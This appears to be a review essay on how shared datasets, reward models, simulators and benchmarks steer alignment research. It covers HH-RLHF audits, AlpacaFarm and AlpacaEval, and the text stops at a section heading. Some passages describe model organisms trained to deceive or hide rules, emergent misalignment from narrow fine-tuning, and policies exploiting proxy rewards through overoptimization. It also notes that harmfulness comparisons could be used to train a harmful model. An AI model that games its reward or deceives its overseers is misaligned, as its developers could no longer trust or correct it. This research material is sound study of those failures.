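# Shared experimental artifacts and their influence on alignment research agendas

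## What shared research artifacts are and how they can steer a field

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the work is now experimental and requires materials such as records of which answers people prefer, models to train or inspect, and other models to grade the results. Few research groups make all of these themselves. A shared artifact is a dataset, model, evaluator or code base that one group releases and other groups use in their own experiments.

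In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described a collection of human judgments that the AI company Anthropic later released. They argued that open data is the easiest way for groups to check one another's results, and regretted that alignment researchers did not usually publish their data.

The worry about sharing artifacts comes from older work on machine learning in general. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, says that benchmark datasets (standard collections on which researchers score and compare their systems) play a critical role in setting the field's goals, values and research agendas. A research agenda is the set of questions that a group considers worth studying and possible to study, and shared artifacts most clearly affect which of them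 are possible to study. A narrower worry is that every artifact has peculiarities that affect results without being part of the question. If fifty papers use one dataset, they share its peculiarities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The RLHF loop

Many of these artifacts are parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or substitutes for a part of it. RLHF trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and a stock of prompts, which are questions and requests. For each prompt, the model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. Bai and colleagues did this in live chat, where a paid crowdworker typed a message, chose between two replies, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.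 The prompts, pairs of answers and choices make up a preference dataset.

People cannot grade every answer that a model writes during training; Bai and colleagues used about half a million prompts at that stage. So researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The usual way to turn two such numbers into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry formula:

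P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, that a rater will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Because only the difference matters, a reward score means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the training penalty for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

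The last step optimizes the language model, which researchers now call the policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is a proxy for the people whose choices it learned from, and with enough optimization the policy produces answers that score well but that people would not like. Overoptimization means optimizing past the point where a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

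Three more terms recur in this literature:

- A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one moment of training.
- An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in an evaluation, where human readers would otherwise do so.
- KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers that the optimized policy writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become; it is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

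To keep the policy near its starting point, many RLHF recipes reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. Bai and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats, more than their runs typically reached, would lower the reward by 0.1. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

The improved policy can write new pairs for people to compare, so the procedure can be repeated. Bai and colleagues repeated it for about five weeks, updating the models roughly weekly. Lambert explains that models differ in how they write, so preference data work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A released dataset cannot meet that condition for most of its users. It contains one group's prompts, answers from that group's models and the choices of one pool of raters, all fixed at the time of collection.

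### What each kind of artifact replaces

Researchers can use released preference data instead of paying for new human labels. Lambert says one human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, and considers a contract of about $500,000 with a labelling company small. By default, these contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

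A simulated annotator replaces human raters with a language model prompted to choose between answers as they would. Lambert puts the price of one of its labels at under a cent. At these rates, the 86,000 comparisons in the first batch of data that Bai and colleagues collected would cost at least $86,000 from people and less than $860 from a model. That is a wider gap than the factor of 45 that Dubois, Li and colleagues reported for their simulator in *AlpacaFarm*. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic data have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias remains and affects everyone who trains on the labels.

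Research on overoptimization needs a true score to compare with the proxy. The direct way to get one is to have crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from many points in training, which Bai and colleagues called "slow and expensive". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a gold reward model, which is a fixed reward model that an experiment treats as the true preference, because it can grade any number of answers.

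Model suites give researchers a substitute for access to a developer's private training runs. A suite is a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way so that researchers can compare them, and the most useful suites include checkpoints from throughout training. Few outsiders could pay to train a suite themselves. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia* after finding that earlier work on how models develop during training had mostly used models or checkpoints that were not public.

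Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular unwanted or unnatural behaviour, called the planted behaviour, so that they can study it. The failures they stand in for may not exist yet. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post by Anthropic researchers, argues for this work because there was almost no strong empirical evidence of the failures that worried them most, such as a model deceiving the people training it. The post suggests that such failures need several abilities and tendencies to occur together, so it proposes demonstrating these components one at a time. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk, compares the approach to mouse studies, in which scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Model organisms are also useful for testing detection methods, because researchers know what they planted and can tell whether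 a method has found it.

### Four ways an artifact can steer research

The most obvious way a shared artifact can steer a field is by making some experiments cheaper than others. Lambert credits cheap synthetic labels with opening RLHF experiments to many people who had been priced out. A simulated annotator lowers the cost of testing which training algorithm produces the answers that win the most comparisons. But it does little to reduce the cost of studying the questions about human raters that Lambert lists as open: whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, whether repetitive labelling shifts their preferences, and how many people it takes to represent a population. Those studies cost as much as before, and now look expensive by comparison.

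An artifact can also become the expected basis of comparison. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), a critique of the field's habits, acknowledges that familiar datasets have advantages: a new method can be compared directly with older ones, and the results are easier to interpret because other people have presumably studied the data. These advantages make other datasets awkward to use, since a researcher who chooses one gives up the comparison and has to explain why. Four years after Bai and colleagues described their data, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still called them "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

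Researchers who reuse a dataset also inherit the assumptions behind it. In the part of their data that concerns harm, Bai and colleagues asked raters to pick the *more* harmful of two replies, because they wanted to explore how badly the models could behave. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on. The data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, and early models trained on it gave evasive stock answers to anything sensitive. Bai and colleagues explained this and advised others to have raters pick the less harmful reply instead, but later users of the data inherit the problem whether or not they have read the advice. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), which treats datasets as a kind of infrastructure, says that people commonly forget the particular circumstances in which an established dataset was made, or take them for granted. *Beyond the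 Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the same Anthropic data, surveyed the 100 most influential papers citing the original study and reports that some limitations of the dataset reappear in the literature as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues did believe that the trade-off was real, but they attributed part of it to how they had collected the data.

Finally, released parts make it easier to build the next study in the same way. Dubois and colleagues released their data, checkpoints and training code together, and a group that starts from such a release can have a follow-up running quickly if it keeps roughly the same design. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also offers new datasets and model organisms as tools for future research. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misbehave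 much more broadly. The paper's tools produce this effect in models with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), where earlier work had used 32 billion, so the experiment can run on a single ordinary graphics card. This makes it easier to study misalignment that someone has induced by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), but no easier to look for misalignment elsewhere.

### What would count as evidence of steering

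Wide use is the weakest evidence that an artifact has steered a field. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* reports that by 2024 Anthropic's dataset had over 1000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models. At that scale, a peculiarity of the data could have spread widely, but the counts don't show that the dataset changed anyone's research questions. They would look the same if researchers had settled on their questions first and then used whatever suitable data was easiest to get.

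A researcher's stated reason for a choice is better evidence, because it ties a particular decision to a particular artifact. The remark about a standard benchmark only half qualifies, since it is part of a description of the data, not a defense of the choice. Biderman and colleagues were more explicit, saying they kept to English training text partly because no multilingual dataset was as widely used. But researchers tend to give reasons that reviewers will accept, and an artifact's availability is seldom one of them.

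The strongest evidence comes from swapping the artifact and repeating the experiment. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 released model organisms, each trained to follow a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained the models to copy target answers. Wang and colleagues retrained each one from the same starting model, with the same rule, but used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They found that the released organisms were damaged in ways unrelated to the rule. The organisms scored 86% of the starting model's level on a test of general conversation, and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked, where 100% would mean indistinguishable from the starting model. The retrained versions scored significantly higher on both.

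Wang and colleagues then ran nine interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a model has learned, on the old and new versions. One of them, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate computations into words. Its success at recovering the rule tended to improve more in organisms whose general abilities had improved more. This is a correlation across organisms, and changes in the quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Still, a test of the logit lens on the released models alone would partly have measured how developers had trained those models.

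Even a swap of this kind gives direct evidence only about results, and indirect evidence about agendas. To show that an artifact changed which questions a field asked, we would need to know what the same people would have studied without it, which nobody can test. For example, Bai and colleagues took the aims behind Anthropic's dataset, that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless, from an earlier paper, published in 2021. When later researchers divide alignment into helpfulness and harmlessness, the dataset may be the reason, or the older idea may have led to both the dataset and the later work.

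## Released datasets of human preferences

Bai and colleagues collected the data that Anthropic released as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless." OpenAI had already released a dataset of summary comparisons in 2020, and in 2023 another group published UltraFeedback, in which all the judgments come from a language model. The three datasets differ in who or what made the judgments, what was judged, and how much of each judgment was recorded.

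### How the three datasets were made

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They started from about three million posts whose writers had added a short summary, and kept 123,169 of them. For each comparison, a paid labeler read a post and picked the better of two summaries, each written by one of various models or by the post's writer. The released data contain 64,832 of these comparisons.

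The labelers, hired through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, stood in for the researchers, who could not make so many comparisons themselves. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers liked but its researchers did not. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other on 73%, which suggests that even careful people who share a definition of quality often disagree on such pairs.

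A labeler's choice between two summaries doesn't record the reason for it. A summary may have won because it was more accurate or because it was longer, and the reward model has to infer which. The larger of the two main reward models learned to give length too much weight. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, that model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

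Bai and colleagues took a looser approach, letting workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They recruited most of their workers in the United States through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, without checking whether the workers' choices matched the researchers' own. At the time of this selection, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. A later check of about 320 comparisons found that workers and researchers agreed on only 63%. The full collection has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness, from roughly 40,000 conversations.

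Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal, so the data do not record ties or strength of preference. The labels are also weak evidence of whether a reply is true. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

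Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, instead of human raters. According to *AIR* (2025), an analysis of preference datasets, they gathered 63,967 prompts from six sources. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), they then chose four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt, and GPT-4 scored each of the roughly 256,000 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote comments. The scores and comments give more detail than a simple choice between answers, but they are the opinions of one model, and GPT-4 did not score harmlessness.

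To show that these opinions resembled human ones, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model and tested it on four older, human-labelled datasets, including HH-RLHF and the summary comparisons. Later researchers have reused UltraFeedback. *AIR* used all of its prompts for experiments, and *Alignment Data Map* used 19,579 of its entries.

### Anthropic's argument for release

Bai and colleagues argued that alignment data should be treated as a public good. In their view, private companies were deciding behind closed doors how AI systems should behave, and outsiders could not easily contribute because nobody had told them what kind of data would be useful. Because several projects had succeeded with comparisons, an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could now collect a high-quality dataset and give the wider public a say in it. Developers could use the data for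 training and testing, and it might begin to set standards for AI behaviour.

Bai and colleagues expected commercial interests to hinder the sharing of alignment data. A company might build its alignment data from users' conversations and then cite privacy as a reason not to share it. They therefore wanted developers to publish alignment data and keep it separate from commercial data. They warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if companies protected alignment as a competitive advantage.

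Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can do harm, but they went too far in thinking that no such argument could be made about alignment data. Their own paper points out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. A bug in an earlier project had already done this by accident, making a model optimize for negative sentiment. Someone could also train a harmful model using a collection of 44,000 comparisons that identify the more harmful reply.

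Bai and colleagues considered crowdworkers' common sense good enough for testing whether a training technique works, and said they had avoided the question of how deployed systems should behave. Later users have sometimes read more into the labels. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls preference data "the carriers of genuine human values".

### What later work inherited from the format

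Researchers were asking people to choose between two answers before these datasets existed. Stiennon and colleagues took their reward modelling from research on ranking search results, and cited evidence favouring comparisons over ratings. Bai and colleagues had found in earlier work that training on ranked comparisons scaled better than many other techniques. LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period, learned from absolute ratings instead. Earlier work on training methods therefore explains the use of comparisons better than the datasets do.

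The Bradley–Terry formula can be extended to include ties, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) cites a 1970 extension that does this. But once a dataset contains only a chosen and a rejected answer for each comparison, its users cannot tell which comparisons were close.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method introduced in 2023, made this stripped-down format even more convenient. It skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs, by putting the following quantity in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

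r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training has made it much more likely. To use the method, a researcher needs only a starting model and a file of chosen and rejected answers. The supply of such files may have encouraged people to develop the method, but this is a guess.

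Comparisons in HH-RLHF can come after several turns of conversation, but each one covers only the next reply. Bai and colleagues also trained the policy to write one reply at a time, because training it over several turns would have required another model to play the human. The dataset has no labels for whether a whole conversation went well, so someone studying how a model gradually misleads a user would have to collect new data.

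To train on helpfulness and summary comparisons together, Bai and colleagues also put the older summary data into chat format, with a person asking for a summary and an assistant providing it. Large models trained on the mixture did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. As model size increased, accuracy followed a fairly simple trend on the helpfulness comparisons, but on the summaries it changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sharp change was related to the size of the model that had written the summaries, which had about six billion parameters. That would make the change partly a peculiarity of the data.

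There is a stronger case that HH-RLHF shaped the division of good behaviour into helpfulness and harmlessness, although the aims are older. Honesty was a third aim, but Bai and colleagues expected other techniques to work better for it, so they collected no separate honesty data and told workers to pick the more "helpful and honest" reply. UltraFeedback uses four criteria, which shows that reward modelling does not require these two axes.

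HH-RLHF also keeps helpfulness and harmfulness in separate conversations. Workers judged each in its own task, and neither task required them to weigh one against the other. PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset that Buyl and colleagues also examined, labels the same pairs for both, and for overall preference.

### Audits of HH-RLHF

Liu and colleagues cleaned the dataset to produce CHH-RLHF. They showed GPT-4 each pair four times and asked it to choose the better answer. If at least three of the four choices agreed, they kept the pair and used GPT-4's choice as the label. In the training data, GPT-4's choice matched the original label on 51,714 pairs and differed from it on 20,938, or 29% of the pairs they kept. They removed another 3,604 pairs because an answer was empty, the two answers were identical, the preferred answer was toxic, or GPT-4's choices were evenly split. The data they started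 with was less than half the size of the full training set.

GPT-4 reversed pairs in some parts of the test data much more often than in others. Among the pairs that Liu and colleagues kept, it reversed 24% of the earliest helpfulness comparisons and 45% of the latest, in which workers had judged answers from models already trained with RLHF. The second rate is close to the 50% that random choice would give. Bai and colleagues had expected something like this because it is harder to pick the better of two good answers.

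The rate was 38% for the harmfulness comparisons, but Liu and colleagues had told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the original workers had judged harm alone. A curt refusal could reasonably win under the workers' instruction and lose under GPT-4's, so some of the "wrong" labels may be correct answers to the question Anthropic asked.

Liu and colleagues then used the cleaned test data to evaluate ten models that can score answers, most of them reward models from earlier alignment work. The models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. To check whether these figures were meaningful, the researchers trained a policy with each of four similarly sized reward models and had people compare each policy's answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

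| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test data | Policy's answer won | Policy's answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 2% |

Reward models that were more accurate on the cleaned labels generally produced better policies. People judged the policies, so this result supports using the cleaned labels to test reward models, although it rests on only four models, which differ in more than accuracy. The evidence that cleaning improves training is weaker. DPO on the cleaned data raised one model's average score from −10.1 to −9.4 and another's from −9.3 to −9.0, but a different reward model assigned those scores, so it is hard to say whether a reader would notice the difference.

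Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of an open reward model to study what it learns from HH-RLHF. Its developers had trained the first version on three other preference datasets and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. Across 160,800 pairs, adding HH-RLHF raised agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. The second version still contradicted the label on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. On 8% of the pairs, the first version agreed with the label and the second did not.

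The reward model was small, with 435 million parameters, but that is probably not the main reason. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their own models on new helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 72%. A model more than 200 times larger would still get over a quarter of new comparisons wrong.

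To look for the cause, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, mark whether each text had each of 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on HH-RLHF did have the intended effect on the reward model, which, other features being equal, scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. But in 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either text. This figure probably overstates the number of ties, because a yes-or-no mark cannot show that one helpful answer is better than another.

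When GPT-4 Turbo scored one text higher than the other, its preference matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as people did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. The reward model's apparent mistakes were therefore concentrated in pairs where GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the human label. Revel and colleagues concluded that confusion in the dataset was a significant cause of these apparent mistakes, and their manual checks confirmed that the two texts were often indistinguishable.

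Buyl and colleagues asked how much freedom annotators had and how they used it. They took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in a pair better followed each one. If some principles favoured one answer and none favoured the other, they counted this as a consensus for the favoured answer. Human labels went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in the harmfulness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time for the overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF.

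When principles conflicted, people's choices showed which ones mattered more to them. Buyl and colleagues used such choices to rank the principles for people and for several models, then measured the share of principle pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from people. For DeepSeek-V3, the share was 52.8% on HH-RLHF and 16.1% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A researcher with only one of these datasets would conclude that DeepSeek-V3's priorities were either nothing like people's or fairly close to them, depending on the dataset.

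The three audits' figures for HH-RLHF (29%, 26% and 28.9%) don't independently confirm that over a quarter of the labels are wrong, because they measure different things and all three audits relied on a model from the GPT-4 family, either to judge the labels or to explain the disagreement. Judgments also vary between models. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4o went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, as expected given that its own judgments defined the consensus, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Human judges differ too, and the researchers who worked on the summaries disagreed with each other 27% of the time. HH-RLHF is clearly noisy, but the audits don't show how many of its labels are mistakes and how many are close calls.

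### Training material and yardstick in image generation

Preference data have played a similar role in research on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few releases from 2023 became shared resources. ImageReward came with 137,000 human comparisons and a ready-made reward model. Pick-a-Pic supplied more than 851,000 preferences for one later training method, and other researchers evaluated images with PickScore, a metric learned from the same dataset.

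Researchers have used these resources both to train models and to grade them. The 2024 paper on Diffusion-KTO, a training method, cites ImageReward and PickScore results as evidence that the method outperforms its competitors. Such scores are convenient because human studies are expensive. But if researchers train a model on Pick-a-Pic and report its PickScore, the model and the grader have learned from the same choices, and a high score may partly reflect the shared tastes of one group of raters. Liu and colleagues point out that reward models for text are also used for both training and grading.

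The image case also offers some evidence of an effect on research questions. Lamba and colleagues write in their survey that once a reward model such as ImageReward was available, the bottleneck moved to using it effectively. Two later methods, AlignProp and DRaFT, calculate how small changes to the image generator would change the reward, then adjust the generator accordingly. This requires a reward with a mathematical gradient, which a neural network has and a human rater does not. These methods therefore depend on having a reward model, but not on ImageReward specifically. The survey also suggests that ImageReward "likely accelerated" the field, which is a plausible judgment but not a measured effect.

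### Only released data can be audited

Outsiders could find the flaws in HH-RLHF only because Anthropic published it, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Buyl and colleagues say they examined just two datasets because so little preference data is openly available. Companies' private datasets may be cleaner or much worse, and nobody outside can check. Comparing HH-RLHF's known error rate with the unknown rates of private data would penalize Anthropic for its openness.

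The reply is a better argument for releasing the data than for relying on one dataset. The audits by Liu and colleagues and by Revel and colleagues came two years after Bai and colleagues described the data, and by then many groups had trained on it. Demand was still high in 2024, when Revel and colleagues counted about 330,000 downloads in one month and 108,000 in the next. The release also left out the ratings, recorded in Anthropic's interface, of how strongly each worker preferred the chosen response. With those ratings, auditors could have separated many close calls from mistakes without using GPT-4.

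## AlpacaFarm and simulated human feedback

AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2023, provides simulated annotators that can compare any two answers on request. They built it so that researchers could try many training methods in simulation, then use the best ones to train on real human feedback. A released preference dataset is less suited to this because its raters are not available to judge a new policy's answers. The package combines cheap preference labels with an automatic evaluation and working code for several methods. The evaluation later grew into AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which many papers about preference training report results.

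### How the simulator works

The instructions come from an earlier Stanford project. For Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), researchers gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 175 human-written examples and had it generate 52,000 instructions with answers. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of these into four parts:

- 10,000 instructions with answers, to teach a starting model to follow instructions
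- 10,000 instructions for collecting preferences
- 20,000 instructions without answers, for methods that generate their own during training
- 2,000 for development and tuning

The starting model was LLaMA 7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on the first 10,000 examples. It wrote two answers to each instruction in the preference part, and an annotator chose between them.

Each of the 13 simulated annotators is a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003, which had written the instructions. The prompts differ in their worked examples, their format and how many comparisons they present at once. Two prompts tell GPT-4 to favour longer or shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers because the models tended to pick whichever came first. For training data, they also reversed a quarter of the choices at random.

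The automatic evaluation uses the same 13 annotators without the random reversals. They compare a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The instructions come from five public test sets, including 129 from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. To check that this mixture was realistic, the researchers evaluated 11 systems on it and on 200 requests people had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca. The two sets of win rates were strongly correlated (r² = 0.97). However, the researchers had excluded toxic and unsafe questions from the 200 requests, so this check doesn't test how a model handles harmful ones.

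The last part is code for six training methods. Two of them learn directly from the pairs. Binary FeedME continues ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and binary reward conditioning marks each answer as good or bad during training, then asks the model for a good one. The other four first train a reward model:

- Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy.
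- Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on the winners of best-of-n sampling.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher reward, with a penalty for KL divergence.
- Quark sorts answers into groups by reward and trains on the top group.

The paper also reports some results for DPO. Later studies of overoptimization used a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm as a gold standard.

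### Why the labels contain deliberate errors

Dubois and colleagues first simulated human feedback with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the researchers trained with PPO for longer or drew more answers for best-of-n sampling, but with GPT-4's labels they kept rising. Best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Despite this agreement with people, a researcher relying on GPT-4's labels would have greatly overestimated how much a policy can safely be optimized.

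The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. A reward model can learn a consistent annotator's preferences accurately, which leaves few errors for the policy to exploit. The pool of 13 annotators raised the disagreement rate to 26%, and the random reversals raised it to 43%.

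Reversing some of the labels mattered more for producing overoptimization than using a variety of annotators. In a test with best-of-n sampling, the 13 annotators without reversals produced no overoptimization. The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization.

AlpacaFarm's designers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced overoptimization, so its match with human data is weak evidence that they found the right cause. The simulator also reverses labels at random, as often for obvious choices as for close ones, whereas people probably disagree more when two answers are similar in quality. AlpacaFarm is useful for testing whether a method works with noisy labels, but a study that used it to examine how human disagreement affects reward models would partly be measuring the effect of the 25% reversal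 rate.

### What it costs

Dubois and colleagues give several figures for how much simulated feedback saves. They paid crowdworkers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while the 13 simulated annotators cost $12, which is 25 times cheaper. To reverse a quarter of the training labels, they replaced half of all the labels with coin tosses, since half of the tosses would match the annotator's choice anyway. They therefore paid for only half the labels, which lowered the price to $6 and made the simulated feedback 50 times cheaper than crowdworkers. The paper's introduction and the project announcement give a factor of 45.

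According to the announcement, the whole procedure costs under $200 and takes under 24 hours. About $70 pays for the labels and one evaluation, $63 for training the starting model and the reward model, and another $63 for PPO. With human annotators, the labels alone cost $3,000, and each further model cost $242 to evaluate. Anyone comparing dozens of variants therefore saves more on evaluation than on labels.

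### What the human comparison supports

Dubois and colleagues mainly tested whether AlpacaFarm ranks methods the way human feedback does. They trained models on simulated preferences and evaluated them with simulated annotators, then used the same methods to train models on human preferences and had people evaluate the results. The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003. The two supervised rows are baselines that used no preference data.

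| System | Simulated feedback and evaluation | Human feedback and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94 for these six systems. Adding four models that the researchers evaluated but did not train, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, raises it to 0.98, the paper's headline figure. Comparing those models gives little information about training methods, and GPT-4 and the original LLaMA are so far apart in quality that almost any evaluation would rank them correctly.

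The result supports using the simulator to find large differences, such as the advantage of PPO over binary FeedME. It gives less support for using the simulator to find small ones. The two supervised models differed by 2.5 points in simulation and by 3.6 points in the opposite direction when people judged them. The researchers left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human tests because both had done poorly in development, so the comparison could not show whether the simulator had led them to reject a good method.

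Training settings also do not carry over from simulation to human feedback. The best weight for the KL penalty was 0.02 with human feedback and 0.002 in simulation. Dubois and colleagues note that they fine-tuned only LLaMA 7B and that the instructions were simple requests without follow-up turns.

The validation also does not cover the models trained in the simulator. In simulation, PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47%. But when people judged the outputs, a PPO model trained on simulated labels won 43% of the time, against 44% for the starting model. PPO trained with a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and PPO trained on human labels reached 55%. The realistic simulator therefore produced a worse model than the unrealistic single prompt. Dubois and colleagues accepted this because they intended researchers to retrain on human data. A paper that trains on AI labels and evaluates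 with an AI judge omits that step, so the correlation of 0.98 does not validate its results.

### From simulator to benchmark

AlpacaEval keeps the 805 instructions but replaces the 13 annotators with one GPT-4 judge. Inconsistent judgments were useful in the simulator because people are inconsistent, but a benchmark needs repeatable results. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo both to generate the baseline answers and to judge other models' answers against them. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, an evaluation takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

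The developers compared possible judges with human choices on about 650 instructions. The original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, and a single person did so 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer came close to the single person, at 62.2%. But when the developers used that rule to rank whole models, the correlation with the human ranking was only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Agreement on individual pairs is therefore a poor predictor of whether a judge can rank models. The ranking test covered only nine models, however, and the developers describe the correlation as "not very reliable" in the documentation.

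The AlpacaEval documentation recommends the benchmark for frequent checks during development but advises against relying on it to decide whether to release a model. It also warns that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could pose. This is a substantial omission for alignment research, since a method can do well on AlpacaEval without making a model more honest or safer.

Papers on preference training nonetheless reported AlpacaEval scores as a main result. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, used AlpacaEval 2, as did *ConfPO* (2025), which trains on selected parts of each answer. *ConfPO* presents its results in a common form, a table of win rates for a new method and its rivals on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. For most of the rivals, the researchers evaluated checkpoints released by the developers of another method,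 SimPO. Reusing checkpoints saves training time and makes papers easier to compare, but any weakness in how SimPO's developers trained those models affects several papers.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) explain their choice by calling their setup, which trains on UltraFeedback and tests on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, "a standard training and instruction-following evaluation framework." This is direct evidence that researchers chose these benchmarks partly because others had.

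### The preference for longer answers

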